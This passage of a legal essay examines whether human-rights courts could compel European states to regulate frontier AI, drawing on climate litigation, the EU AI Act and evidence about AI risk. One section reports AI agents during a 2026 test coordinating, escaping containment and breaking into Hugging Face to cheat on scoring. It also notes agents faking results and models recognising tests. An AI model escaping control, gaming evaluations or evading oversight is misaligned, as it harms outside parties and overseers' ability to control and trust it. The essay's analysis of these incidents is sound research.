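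4. Seek a different remedy. The Dutch judges could end the interference by setting provisions aside, but if the complaint is that no law exists, there is nothing to set aside.

The third step is easier than it looks, because the SyRI ruling, together with the Land of Fires case and *Vilnes*, supports the argument that a government cannot defend its supervision of AI developers if it has never required the information it would need to supervise them. That argument still depends on the second step, because the secrecy would show that the supervision was poor but not that the models were dangerous.

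Neither the European Court in *S. and Marper* nor the Dutch court in the SyRI case said that a state has a special responsibility for everything its companies invent. The European Court was discussing what the police did with people's DNA, and the Dutch judges likewise applied the phrase to a tool that the state used. A claimant might still invoke this responsibility to make a simpler argument, since the European Court spoke of states that pioneer the "development" of technology. In 2025 the British government adopted a plan for the country to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", which sounds like a claim to be a pioneer.

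### When the government runs or funds the model

The gap is smallest when a government itself uses a frontier model. If a Dutch ministry used one to choose whom to investigate for fraud, the SyRI ruling would apply almost directly. The ministry could not defend itself by saying that the developer keeps the details secret. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against a police force that had not checked its facial recognition software for bias. The manufacturer had refused to reveal the training data, but the judges held that the police could not delegate their legal duty.

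The government could have listed SyRI's indicators and points if it had wanted to, but even the developer of a large AI model cannot fully explain why the model gives a particular answer. The ministry would therefore have to rely on compensating safeguards, such as independent testing and a human decision in every case. A successful case against the ministry would protect people from unfair investigations, but the same model would remain available to everyone else.

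The closest case to a claim about catastrophic risk would be one against a government that gave a frontier model control over something that could kill many people, such as the power grid. The claimant could rely on the dangerous activities doctrine, which also covers public activities. The government could not argue that a foreign company had created the danger, and a court could order the government to disconnect the system until an independent party had tested it. The claimant would still have to prove a risk to life, but could do so with evidence about a single system used for a single task.

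Funding a model gives a state less control than running one. But the German collider ruling sets a stricter standard for a state that takes part in a dangerous activity. A government that paid for a company's training run could therefore be responsible if it did not require safety tests as a condition of the funding. A small grant or shareholding would probably be too little involvement, as in the American collider suit. The Dutch government has funded a language model called GPT-NL, but it is far less capable than the frontier models that would worry a claimant.

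## The evidence a court would need about AI risk

Judges can examine a single model that a government funds or puts in charge of a power grid, but a claim that a state has failed to regulate frontier AI in general needs broader evidence. The claimant would have to show that the danger exists, that the government knew or should have known about it, and that some particular measure would reduce it. Climate claimants took most of their proof from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and nothing equivalent exists yet for AI.

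### What the climate reports gave judges

The IPCC's scientists write long assessments, each with a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates discuss the summary line by line and must agree on its wording, in consultation with the scientists (IPCC, 2024). The delegates only "accept" the long assessment as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account.

In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on one such summary. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, large emitters including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened it. This may be bad for the science, but it helps a claimant, because even reluctant governments accepted the remaining text. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, observe that approving the summaries gives member states ownership of the content. A state that has agreed to a statement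 can hardly dispute it in court, and no government tried to do so in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

The reports also contained numbers that lawyers could use. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 400 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still have a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C. Switzerland has about 0.11% of the world's population, so dividing the total equally per person gives the country 0.44 gigatonnes, the figure the Swiss association used. A judge could follow every step, even while doubting that the total should be divided this way.

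Some of the figures useful in climate cases never had line-by-line government approval. For example, the range behind the Dutch order for a 25% emissions cut came from a box in a chapter of the 2007 IPCC assessment, which governments had only accepted. The range gained political weight when governments later endorsed it at climate conferences. An AI claimant could therefore rely on a scientific report that governments had not approved, if they later adopted its findings.

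### Two scientific bodies for AI

The closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to publish. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views. The United States nominated nobody and declined to back this edition.

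Governments took part in the *International AI Safety Report* in ways that help to prove what they knew. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided the secretariat, and a British and an Indian minister wrote forewords. According to the British government's notice about the report's advisers, they will share and promote the findings in their own countries. The Dutch or Swiss government would struggle to argue that it did not know about a report on which its own nominee advised.

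The findings support a claim about misuse better than one about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. On loss of control, however, they write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". A claimant could answer that this statement is out of date, since it relies on evidence published before December 2025, but a government would still quote it.

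The UN's new scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the report found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel as well, said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In the collider case, the German judges wanted a coherent account of how the harm would happen, which the lack of a guarantee does not provide. A government could also point out that Bengio helps lead both bodies, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

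The panel plans a fuller report for 2027, according to *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express. If governments endorsed its findings, as they once endorsed the emissions range, a claimant would have much of the evidence that is now missing.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because some respondents gave very high figures. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%.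 A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers must depend partly on the wording or on who received which question.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought together 80 experts on global dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

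Neither group has proved a good judge of AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by that year, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. An insurer can count past accidents, and an engineer can use a tested theory of how a machine fails. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, they argue, so they are expressing intuitions as numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also dispute how a catastrophe would come about, because they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time for ordinary safeguards. Both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so a government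 could present them as experts from inside the same process.

Their criticism of the numbers is largely right, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A government that accepts it can say that the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, but not that it is negligible. The surveys show that many qualified people take the danger seriously, so a government could not call the warnings isolated.

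### Official tests and official statements

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In controlled tests of the skills a system would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute's testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

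These results are probably the best proof that Britain knew models had dangerous abilities, because a state body produced them. They do not show how likely a model is to use those abilities outside a test, or how much damage would follow. Reassuring results are also open to doubt, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Governments have also acknowledged the risk themselves in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China also joined and which refers to a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They used firmer language about climate change in 2021, when they approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The president of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, Claudia Plattner, expects AI to bring a paradigm shift in cyber threats, according to a commentary in the Berliner Zeitung. When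 the UN panel published its findings, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know." His statement is useful rhetoric for a claimant, but he cannot make admissions on behalf of a member state.

### Warnings from people who build the models

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company conceded in a draft that it is less able to assess its models' safety because they may be aware of being tested.

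American companies list risks partly because investors can sue over ones they conceal, so they may list a risk even if it is unlikely. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Sceptics add that AI developers benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, and that a reputation for caution attracts customers.

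There are good replies to the charge of exaggeration. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. The Berliner Zeitung reports that more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 calling on the American government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Employees who own shares in these companies could lose money if development slowed.

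Not all developers agree. According to Athrappully, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August that people had also feared being left behind by earlier advances, and that each had brought wider prosperity.

The larger legal difficulty is that a company's admission is evidence mainly against the company. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco quote executives' warnings against the firms those executives run. In a case against a state, the same warnings prove what officials could have read, but the state can still argue that the executives are wrong.

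### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

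The Hugging Face incident is the most valuable evidence of 2026 for a claimant, because part of the feared mechanism actually occurred. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and accepts that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". A government could no longer dismiss that possibility as science fiction. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

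The incident also weakens the argument that a state can leave supervision to developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI's security staff did not begin investigating the July activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

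A government would reply that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks. OpenAI regained control, and nobody is known to have died. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, so this incident does not qualify. An escalation from breaking into a company to killing large numbers of people is still a prediction.

The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their text. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. A judge would probably still accept the main facts, because OpenAI admits them and has good reason not to exaggerate its own failure.

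### Turning a forecast into an annual risk

A claimant might compare AI with hazards that the state already limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), generally treats an industrial risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public. Extinction would kill practically everyone, so a person's annual risk of dying that way roughly equals its annual probability.

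If *P* is the chance of extinction over *T* years and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament estimated a 3% chance of extinction in the 78 years to 2100. That is an annual risk of 1 − 0.97^(1/78), which is about 0.00039, or 1 in 2,600. The table repeats the calculation for the superforecasters and for an invented sceptic.

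| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Annual risk | Compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI specialists) | about 1 in 2,600 | about four times the limit |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | about 1 in 20,500 | about half the limit |
| 0.01% (invented sceptic) | about 1 in 780,000 | far below the limit |

A judge who adopted either of the first two rows would decide the question simply by choosing whom to believe. The answer also depends on which limit the judge applies. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the annual risk of an accident that kills at least 100 people to be no more than 1 in 100,000 for a new site, and the superforecasters' estimate is about five times that. The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. If the whole 3% fell within a single decade, the annual risk in those years would be about 1 in 330.

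The calculation is still somewhat useful to a claimant. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to just under 0.8% by 2100. To defend itself by this standard, a government would have to argue that the risk is lower, and it has no measurement to support that either. However, judges could not properly find a breach on the ground that neither side can prove its number.

### Knowing of a danger and knowing what to do about it

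The real and immediate risk test depends partly on what the authorities knew or ought to have known, and the evidence on this point is strong. Governments have acknowledged in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe and have nominated advisers to a scientific report on the risk, and Britain has tested the models itself. Governments can still argue that they knew only that a catastrophe was possible.

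The evidence gives much less support to any specific measure. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. The UN panel described methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. That is a reason to act early, but a judge couldn't use it to decide which action to order.

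A claimant might ask for a law requiring independent safety tests before a company releases a model, but a model that recognises the tests might pass them and still be dangerous. Such a law also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. A rule on how companies must contain models during training and testing would address that incident better, but the incident does not establish how much containment is enough.

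The best-supported measure is a duty to report serious incidents and let outsiders investigate them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The July investigation shows that outsiders can do at least some of this work, but it happened only because OpenAI agreed to it.

Governments can also act faster than they sometimes suggest. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, according to the Berliner Zeitung. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them. The department lifted the restrictions 19 days later. A claimant could cite this to show that a government with a developer on its territory can get a model withdrawn quickly. The claimant would still need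 evidence of which test result or incident should oblige the government to do so.

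## Existing AI law as the state's defence

If a claimant proved that a government knew about the danger from AI, the government would point to its existing laws. As of late 2026, the strength of that defence depends on the country. The EU has binding rules for the most capable models, and the European Commission can enforce them. Britain and Switzerland have no comparable rules. Both have signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force.

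### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that rival the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would need about twelve days for that. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer of such a model must:

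- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a company must judge these risks against its own written criteria, usually with the help of independent evaluators, and send the AI Office a report. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic have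 signed the code, but Meta refused.

Druzin and colleagues write that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. None of its binding articles mentions extinction, but its preamble refers to problems of human control and to models that copy themselves. The code, which appeared after their article, deals with loss of control at length. A European government can therefore say that its law covers the danger. This defence is weakened because each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so the code does not supply the agreed minimum that a judge would need.

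### Enforcement and the gap before release

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also evaluate a model itself, demand changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

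Ordinary residents have little part in enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act gives supervision to the Commission alone and a specific right of complaint only to companies that build on the models. By contrast, when the Act's ban on apps that create fake nude images took effect in December, the Commission noted that individuals and organisations could complain to the authorities or go to court, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The maximum fine for breaking the ban, 7% of turnover, is also more than twice the maximum for neglecting a systemic risk.

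The attack on Hugging Face exposed a possible gap in the Act because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If so, the Act would apply only after containment had failed, which is late to start preventing a loss of control.

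The Commission also seems to know less about AI incidents than its powers suggest. In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred in Europe. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction, and it does not seem to have done either since.

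The Act would probably satisfy a European judge who asked only whether a legal framework exists. It covers much of what the Court requires of states when they regulate dangerous activities, although a developer needs no licence to train or release a model. A claimant would do better to challenge enforcement, as the applicants in the Land of Fires case did. That argument would need a longer record of inaction, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, whereas Italy had failed to act for decades.

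### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No other signatory had done so by late October, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The treaty therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

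The United Kingdom, Switzerland and the United States are among the 21 signatories. The Netherlands has not signed separately, but EU law makes the EU's treaties binding on its member states.

Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This looks like the most useful provision for someone who wants a halt to frontier AI, but it only requires the state to assess the need. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) leaves each party to decide which uses are incompatible and what to do about them. The article also concerns uses of AI, whereas a claimant worried about loss of control would want to restrict training.

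The treaty has several exemptions as well:

- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- It does not cover national defence.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

The last exception would fit an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than the AI Act does, because it depends on what the testing could do, even if nothing has escaped yet. For private companies, however, a state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act. The Treaty Database lists no such declaration from Britain or Switzerland.

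Individuals cannot bring complaints under the treaty. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations. A claimant could still cite the treaty in Strasbourg, because in *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008) the European Court held that it may use treaties the defendant state has not ratified as evidence of common ground. This evidence would be weak because, according to the explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. A government also could not escape its duties under the European Convention by complying with the treaty, because Article 21 preserves existing rights.

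### Britain, Switzerland and the Netherlands as defendants

If a claimant overcame the problems of standing and proof, the European Court of Human Rights would have to decide whether existing law is good enough. The table below sets out the likely dispute in three countries.

| Defendant | Alleged gap | Best answer | Margin of appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Hosts Google DeepMind, but had no frontier AI statute in September 2026 | Its AI Security Institute tests models, and general laws already apply | Wide on the type of rules, narrower on having none |
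| Switzerland | No binding duties for frontier models and no regulator for them | It hosts no leading developer and is preparing to join the AI treaty | Wide, but shrinking if most of Europe regulates |
| Netherlands | Relies on an EU law that may not cover testing before release | EU law sets the rules and the Commission enforces them | Wide where the state has a choice; an additional presumption in its favour where it has none |

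Britain would have the hardest case to defend. Its institute cannot order developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. Britain won the case about the Welsh gas terminals because it had regulated them, but it could not use that defence here. The government might point to planned reforms. In October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed treating software and AI as products, which would make it easier to claim compensation for defects (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). Liability may make companies more careful, but a company could not pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages is a poor substitute for supervision.

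Britain could also argue that its own rules are unnecessary because DeepMind must follow the AI Act to sell its models in the EU. This is a reasonable point about the burden of regulation, since Britain could copy the EU's duties without asking much more of the company. But the Act requires developers to address risks to the EU, and no British authority can enforce it.

Switzerland could make the same argument with more justification, because it has less influence over any developer. It does have some, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all opened offices in Zurich. In February 2025 the Swiss government announced that it would ratify the Framework Convention and change Swiss law where necessary, mostly sector by sector, with a draft due by the end of 2026. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a planned law did not excuse the gap in Swiss climate legislation. But the Court relied there on agreed climate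 goals, and without similar goals for AI it would probably give Switzerland more time.

The margin of appreciation in both countries could shrink as other states legislate. The AI Act applies in 27 of the 46 Council of Europe states, and the Court tends to allow a state less freedom when it departs from a common European approach. But a shared statute shows only that most governments thought regulation wise. To narrow the margin much, a claimant would have to show that those governments also thought regulation necessary to protect life.

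Of the three states, the Netherlands would have the strongest defence in Strasbourg. Its government could point to binding duties, a regulator and penalties under the EU AI Act, although Risse observes in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that the Act's rules for general-purpose models came late and are less developed than the rest. A claimant would therefore have a better chance with matters that the Netherlands still controls, such as protecting the power grid.

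### Why it is hard to challenge the EU itself

A Dutch resident who thinks the AI Act is too weak cannot sue the EU in Strasbourg, because the EU is not a party to the European Convention. The EU's treaties have required it to join since 2009, but its Court of Justice rejected a draft agreement in 2014. Negotiators produced a revised text in 2023, but the EU has still not joined.

If the resident sued the Netherlands instead, the government would rely on *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005). An EU regulation implementing UN sanctions had required Ireland to impound an aircraft that Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish company, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. The European Court held that EU law generally protects human rights as well as the Convention does. It therefore presumes that a state respects the Convention when it does only what EU law strictly requires. Applicants can rebut this *Bosphorus*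 presumption by showing that the protection of their rights was manifestly deficient in the particular case, but they rarely succeed.

The presumption does not apply where the state had a choice. The AI Act "fully harmonises" the rules for putting AI systems on the market, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), so the Netherlands could argue that it may not add its own conditions for selling a model. It could hardly argue this about matters outside the Act, such as national security. If the Act does not cover testing before release, the Netherlands may be free to regulate that testing itself. A government that reads the Act narrowly to spare developers would therefore weaken its claim that EU law left it no choice. It is also unclear how the Court would apply the presumption to a state accused of doing too little, since Ireland was accused of doing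 too much.

The resident could not hold the Netherlands responsible for poor enforcement by the Commission either. In *Connolly* (2008), the Court refused to hold member states responsible for a decision that EU institutions had made without their involvement.

The EU's own courts are hardly more open. In *Carvalho*, 36 people from several countries, including Kenya and Fiji, and an association of young Sami challenged three EU climate laws. They wanted the EU to cut its emissions to at least 50–60% below 1990 levels by 2030, instead of 40%. Under a test from the 1963 *Plaumann* case, they could challenge legislation directly only if it affected them because of something that distinguished them from everyone else. They argued that climate change harms each person differently. The Court of Justice rejected the case in 2021 because such differences were not enough to distinguish them, and they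 could not avoid the test by invoking fundamental rights.

A case brought by someone who fears an AI catastrophe would fail for the same reason, and the two-month deadline for challenging the 2024 Act has also passed. A Dutch judge could still ask the Court of Justice whether the Act is valid, since that procedure has no deadline. But striking down the Act for being too weak would leave people with less protection. At best, the Court could keep the Act in force while legislators improved it.

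### Reasons for a state not to regulate

A government could argue that strict AI rules would harm other interests it has to protect, because it needs strong domestic developers for its economy and its defence. EU leaders planned a summit on competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026). The economic argument would count for more under Article 8 of the European Convention than under Article 2, which has no exception for economic well-being.

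Developers also have rights, but these would seldom prevent moderate regulation. The Convention's first protocol, which Switzerland has never ratified, protects property but lets states control its use in the general interest. Freedom of expression under Article 10 might protect someone who publishes a model for anyone to download. States may restrict that freedom for public safety if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A ban on publication would be much harder to justify than a requirement to test the model first.

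The strongest competing interest is AI's benefit to health. The explanatory report to the Framework Convention lets states consider AI's expected benefits when they assess its risks. But these benefits are a weak reason not to require safety testing. In *Hristozov v Bulgaria* (2012), cancer patients wanted an experimental drug that no country had authorised, and the European Court held that Bulgaria could refuse them access. If a state may withhold an untested treatment from dying people, it is not obliged to let companies release untested AI models in the hope of future cures.

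## Court orders, delays and compliance

If a government could not justify its AI laws in court, the court would still have to get it to change them. Courts have tried to do this in different ways in the best-known climate cases. The Dutch Supreme Court required a specific percentage cut in emissions by a set date, Germany's Constitutional Court gave parliament a deadline to amend the law, and the European Court of Human Rights let Switzerland decide nearly everything about how to comply. All three states have since tightened their climate laws or policies, but they might have done some of this without the rulings.

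### The Netherlands after Urgenda

In 2019 Dutch emissions were only about 18% below their 1990 level, and the Supreme Court's ruling that December left the government a year to reach 25%. The government had just closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam ahead of schedule. In April 2020 it announced a package of about €3 billion, including subsidies for saving energy at home and a plan to cut the output of the remaining coal plants by 75%.

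Statistics Netherlands first put the 2020 emissions cut at 24.5%, which would have breached the order, but the revised figure was slightly above 25%. The government owed much of this to luck. The pandemic reduced driving, a mild winter reduced heating, and cheap gas displaced coal in power generation. The main legal limit on coal plants took effect only in 2022, and the government lifted it that June because it feared gas shortages. Emissions rose again in 2021, and the cut fell back below 25%.

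Christina Voigt, a law professor in Oslo, tells Swissinfo that the ruling led the government to phase out coal power, and that two foreign companies then claimed $3.5 billion in compensation. She says the state eventually paid about $500 million, though an editor's note says the two companies' claims failed. The governing parties had already agreed in 2017 to end coal power by 2030, so the ruling was not solely responsible for the phase-out or its cost.

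### Germany after Neubauer

The German government reacted much faster. It approved a new climate bill less than two weeks after the court published its decision in April 2021, and parliament passed it in June. The amended act raised the 2030 emissions reduction target from 55% to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 with annual limits leading up to it, and moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

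The court had required only planning for the years after 2030. Germany would probably have had to raise its 2030 target anyway, because the EU had just raised its own and a federal election was due in September. The ruling most clearly affected the speed of the change and the years after 2030.

Other courts could also enforce the stricter act. In November 2023 a higher administrative court in Berlin ordered the government to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings, which had exceeded their annual emissions limits. The government appealed, and in 2024 parliament amended the act to remove the rule on which the order was based. Neubauer and others are now challenging that amendment. But parliament kept the main targets, and in 2025 it added a mention of climate neutrality by 2045 to the constitution, in a provision on borrowing for investment.

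### Switzerland after KlimaSeniorinnen

The European Court of Human Rights ordered Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs but prescribed no climate measures. It reasoned that Switzerland, with the help of the Committee of Ministers, was "better placed than the Court" to choose them (paragraph 657 of the judgment, quoted in *Watch this space take 2*, EJIL: Talk!).

In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament objected to the ruling and adopted declarations urging the government to tell the Committee that Switzerland saw no reason to do more. The lower house, which voted 111 to 72, accused the Court of judicial activism. The declarations did not bind the government, which responded more mildly in August. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, it reaffirmed its commitment to the Convention but rejected wider standing for associations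 and maintained that its climate policy already satisfied the judgment. It paid the costs on time and filed three reports between September 2024 and June 2025.

Its main evidence was a revised CO₂ Act covering 2025 to 2030. Parliament had passed that act on 15 March 2024, more than three weeks before the judgment, so the law that closed the gap the Court had identified was not a response to the ruling. The government issued the detailed regulations after the ruling.

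The Committee of Ministers nevertheless "strongly welcomed" the new framework in September 2025. It kept the case open, although ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, describes the decision as a finding that Switzerland had complied. The Committee invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor climate policy and make recommendations, and to ensure that its courts could deal properly with climate cases.

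The Committee also noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz regards this as an evasion. Its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) argues that the government merely added up the emissions its existing plans would produce. The result is a projection of how much Switzerland intends to emit, rather than a carbon budget showing how much it may fairly emit. The Committee considered itself unable to decide how to calculate a budget, so it left the government's method in place.

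In October 2025 Reto Burkard, who is in charge of climate policy at the environment office, said that Switzerland would miss the government's own 2030 target "massively". Projects abroad were supposed to deliver 34 million tonnes of cuts, a third of the planned total. According to press reports that the association cites, two projects in Ghana and Thailand had so far delivered 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04% of that amount.

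On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not create an independent climate council. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) reports the refusal and describes it as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. On 4 December the Committee refused to close the case. Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026) reports that the Committee saw "some risks" of Switzerland missing its 2030 targets and asked for updated information. The Committee welcomed an external review of Swiss climate policy, but asked how the government would monitor that policy effectively by strengthening existing institutions instead of creating a council. The next review is due by December 2027.

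Anliker (2026), in *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil*, a press release for the association and Greenpeace, calls the decision another reprimand, but it is a mild one. The governments on the Committee may one day have to defend their own policies before it, and they have few ways to put pressure on a state that keeps replying politely but does not comply.

### Evidence that rulings change policy

In their 2023 review of global trends in climate litigation, Joana Setzer and Catherine Higham of the London School of Economics judged just over half of the decided cases favourable to climate action. But a favourable judgment does not by itself change policy, as the Swiss case shows. The IPCC assessed the wider literature in 2022 and concluded, with medium confidence, that litigation had influenced the outcome and ambition of climate policy in some cases.

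In *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (2024), Misato Sato and colleagues examined share prices around 108 filings and decisions in climate suits against listed American and European firms. A filing or an unfavourable decision reduced a firm's value by an average of 0.41%, relative to what its earlier performance would predict. Investors therefore take such suits seriously, but the study does not measure emissions or the effect of suing a government.

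The best evidence on how the European Court of Human Rights influences national law comes from its judgments on the rights of gay, lesbian and transgender people. In *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten compared these judgments with the dates on which European countries changed their laws. A judgment against one country made reform substantially more likely in others, including countries whose laws nobody had challenged. A ruling on AI against Britain might therefore influence Switzerland. However, many of those reforms only required a government to stop discriminating, which is far easier than supervising an industry that can threaten to move abroad.

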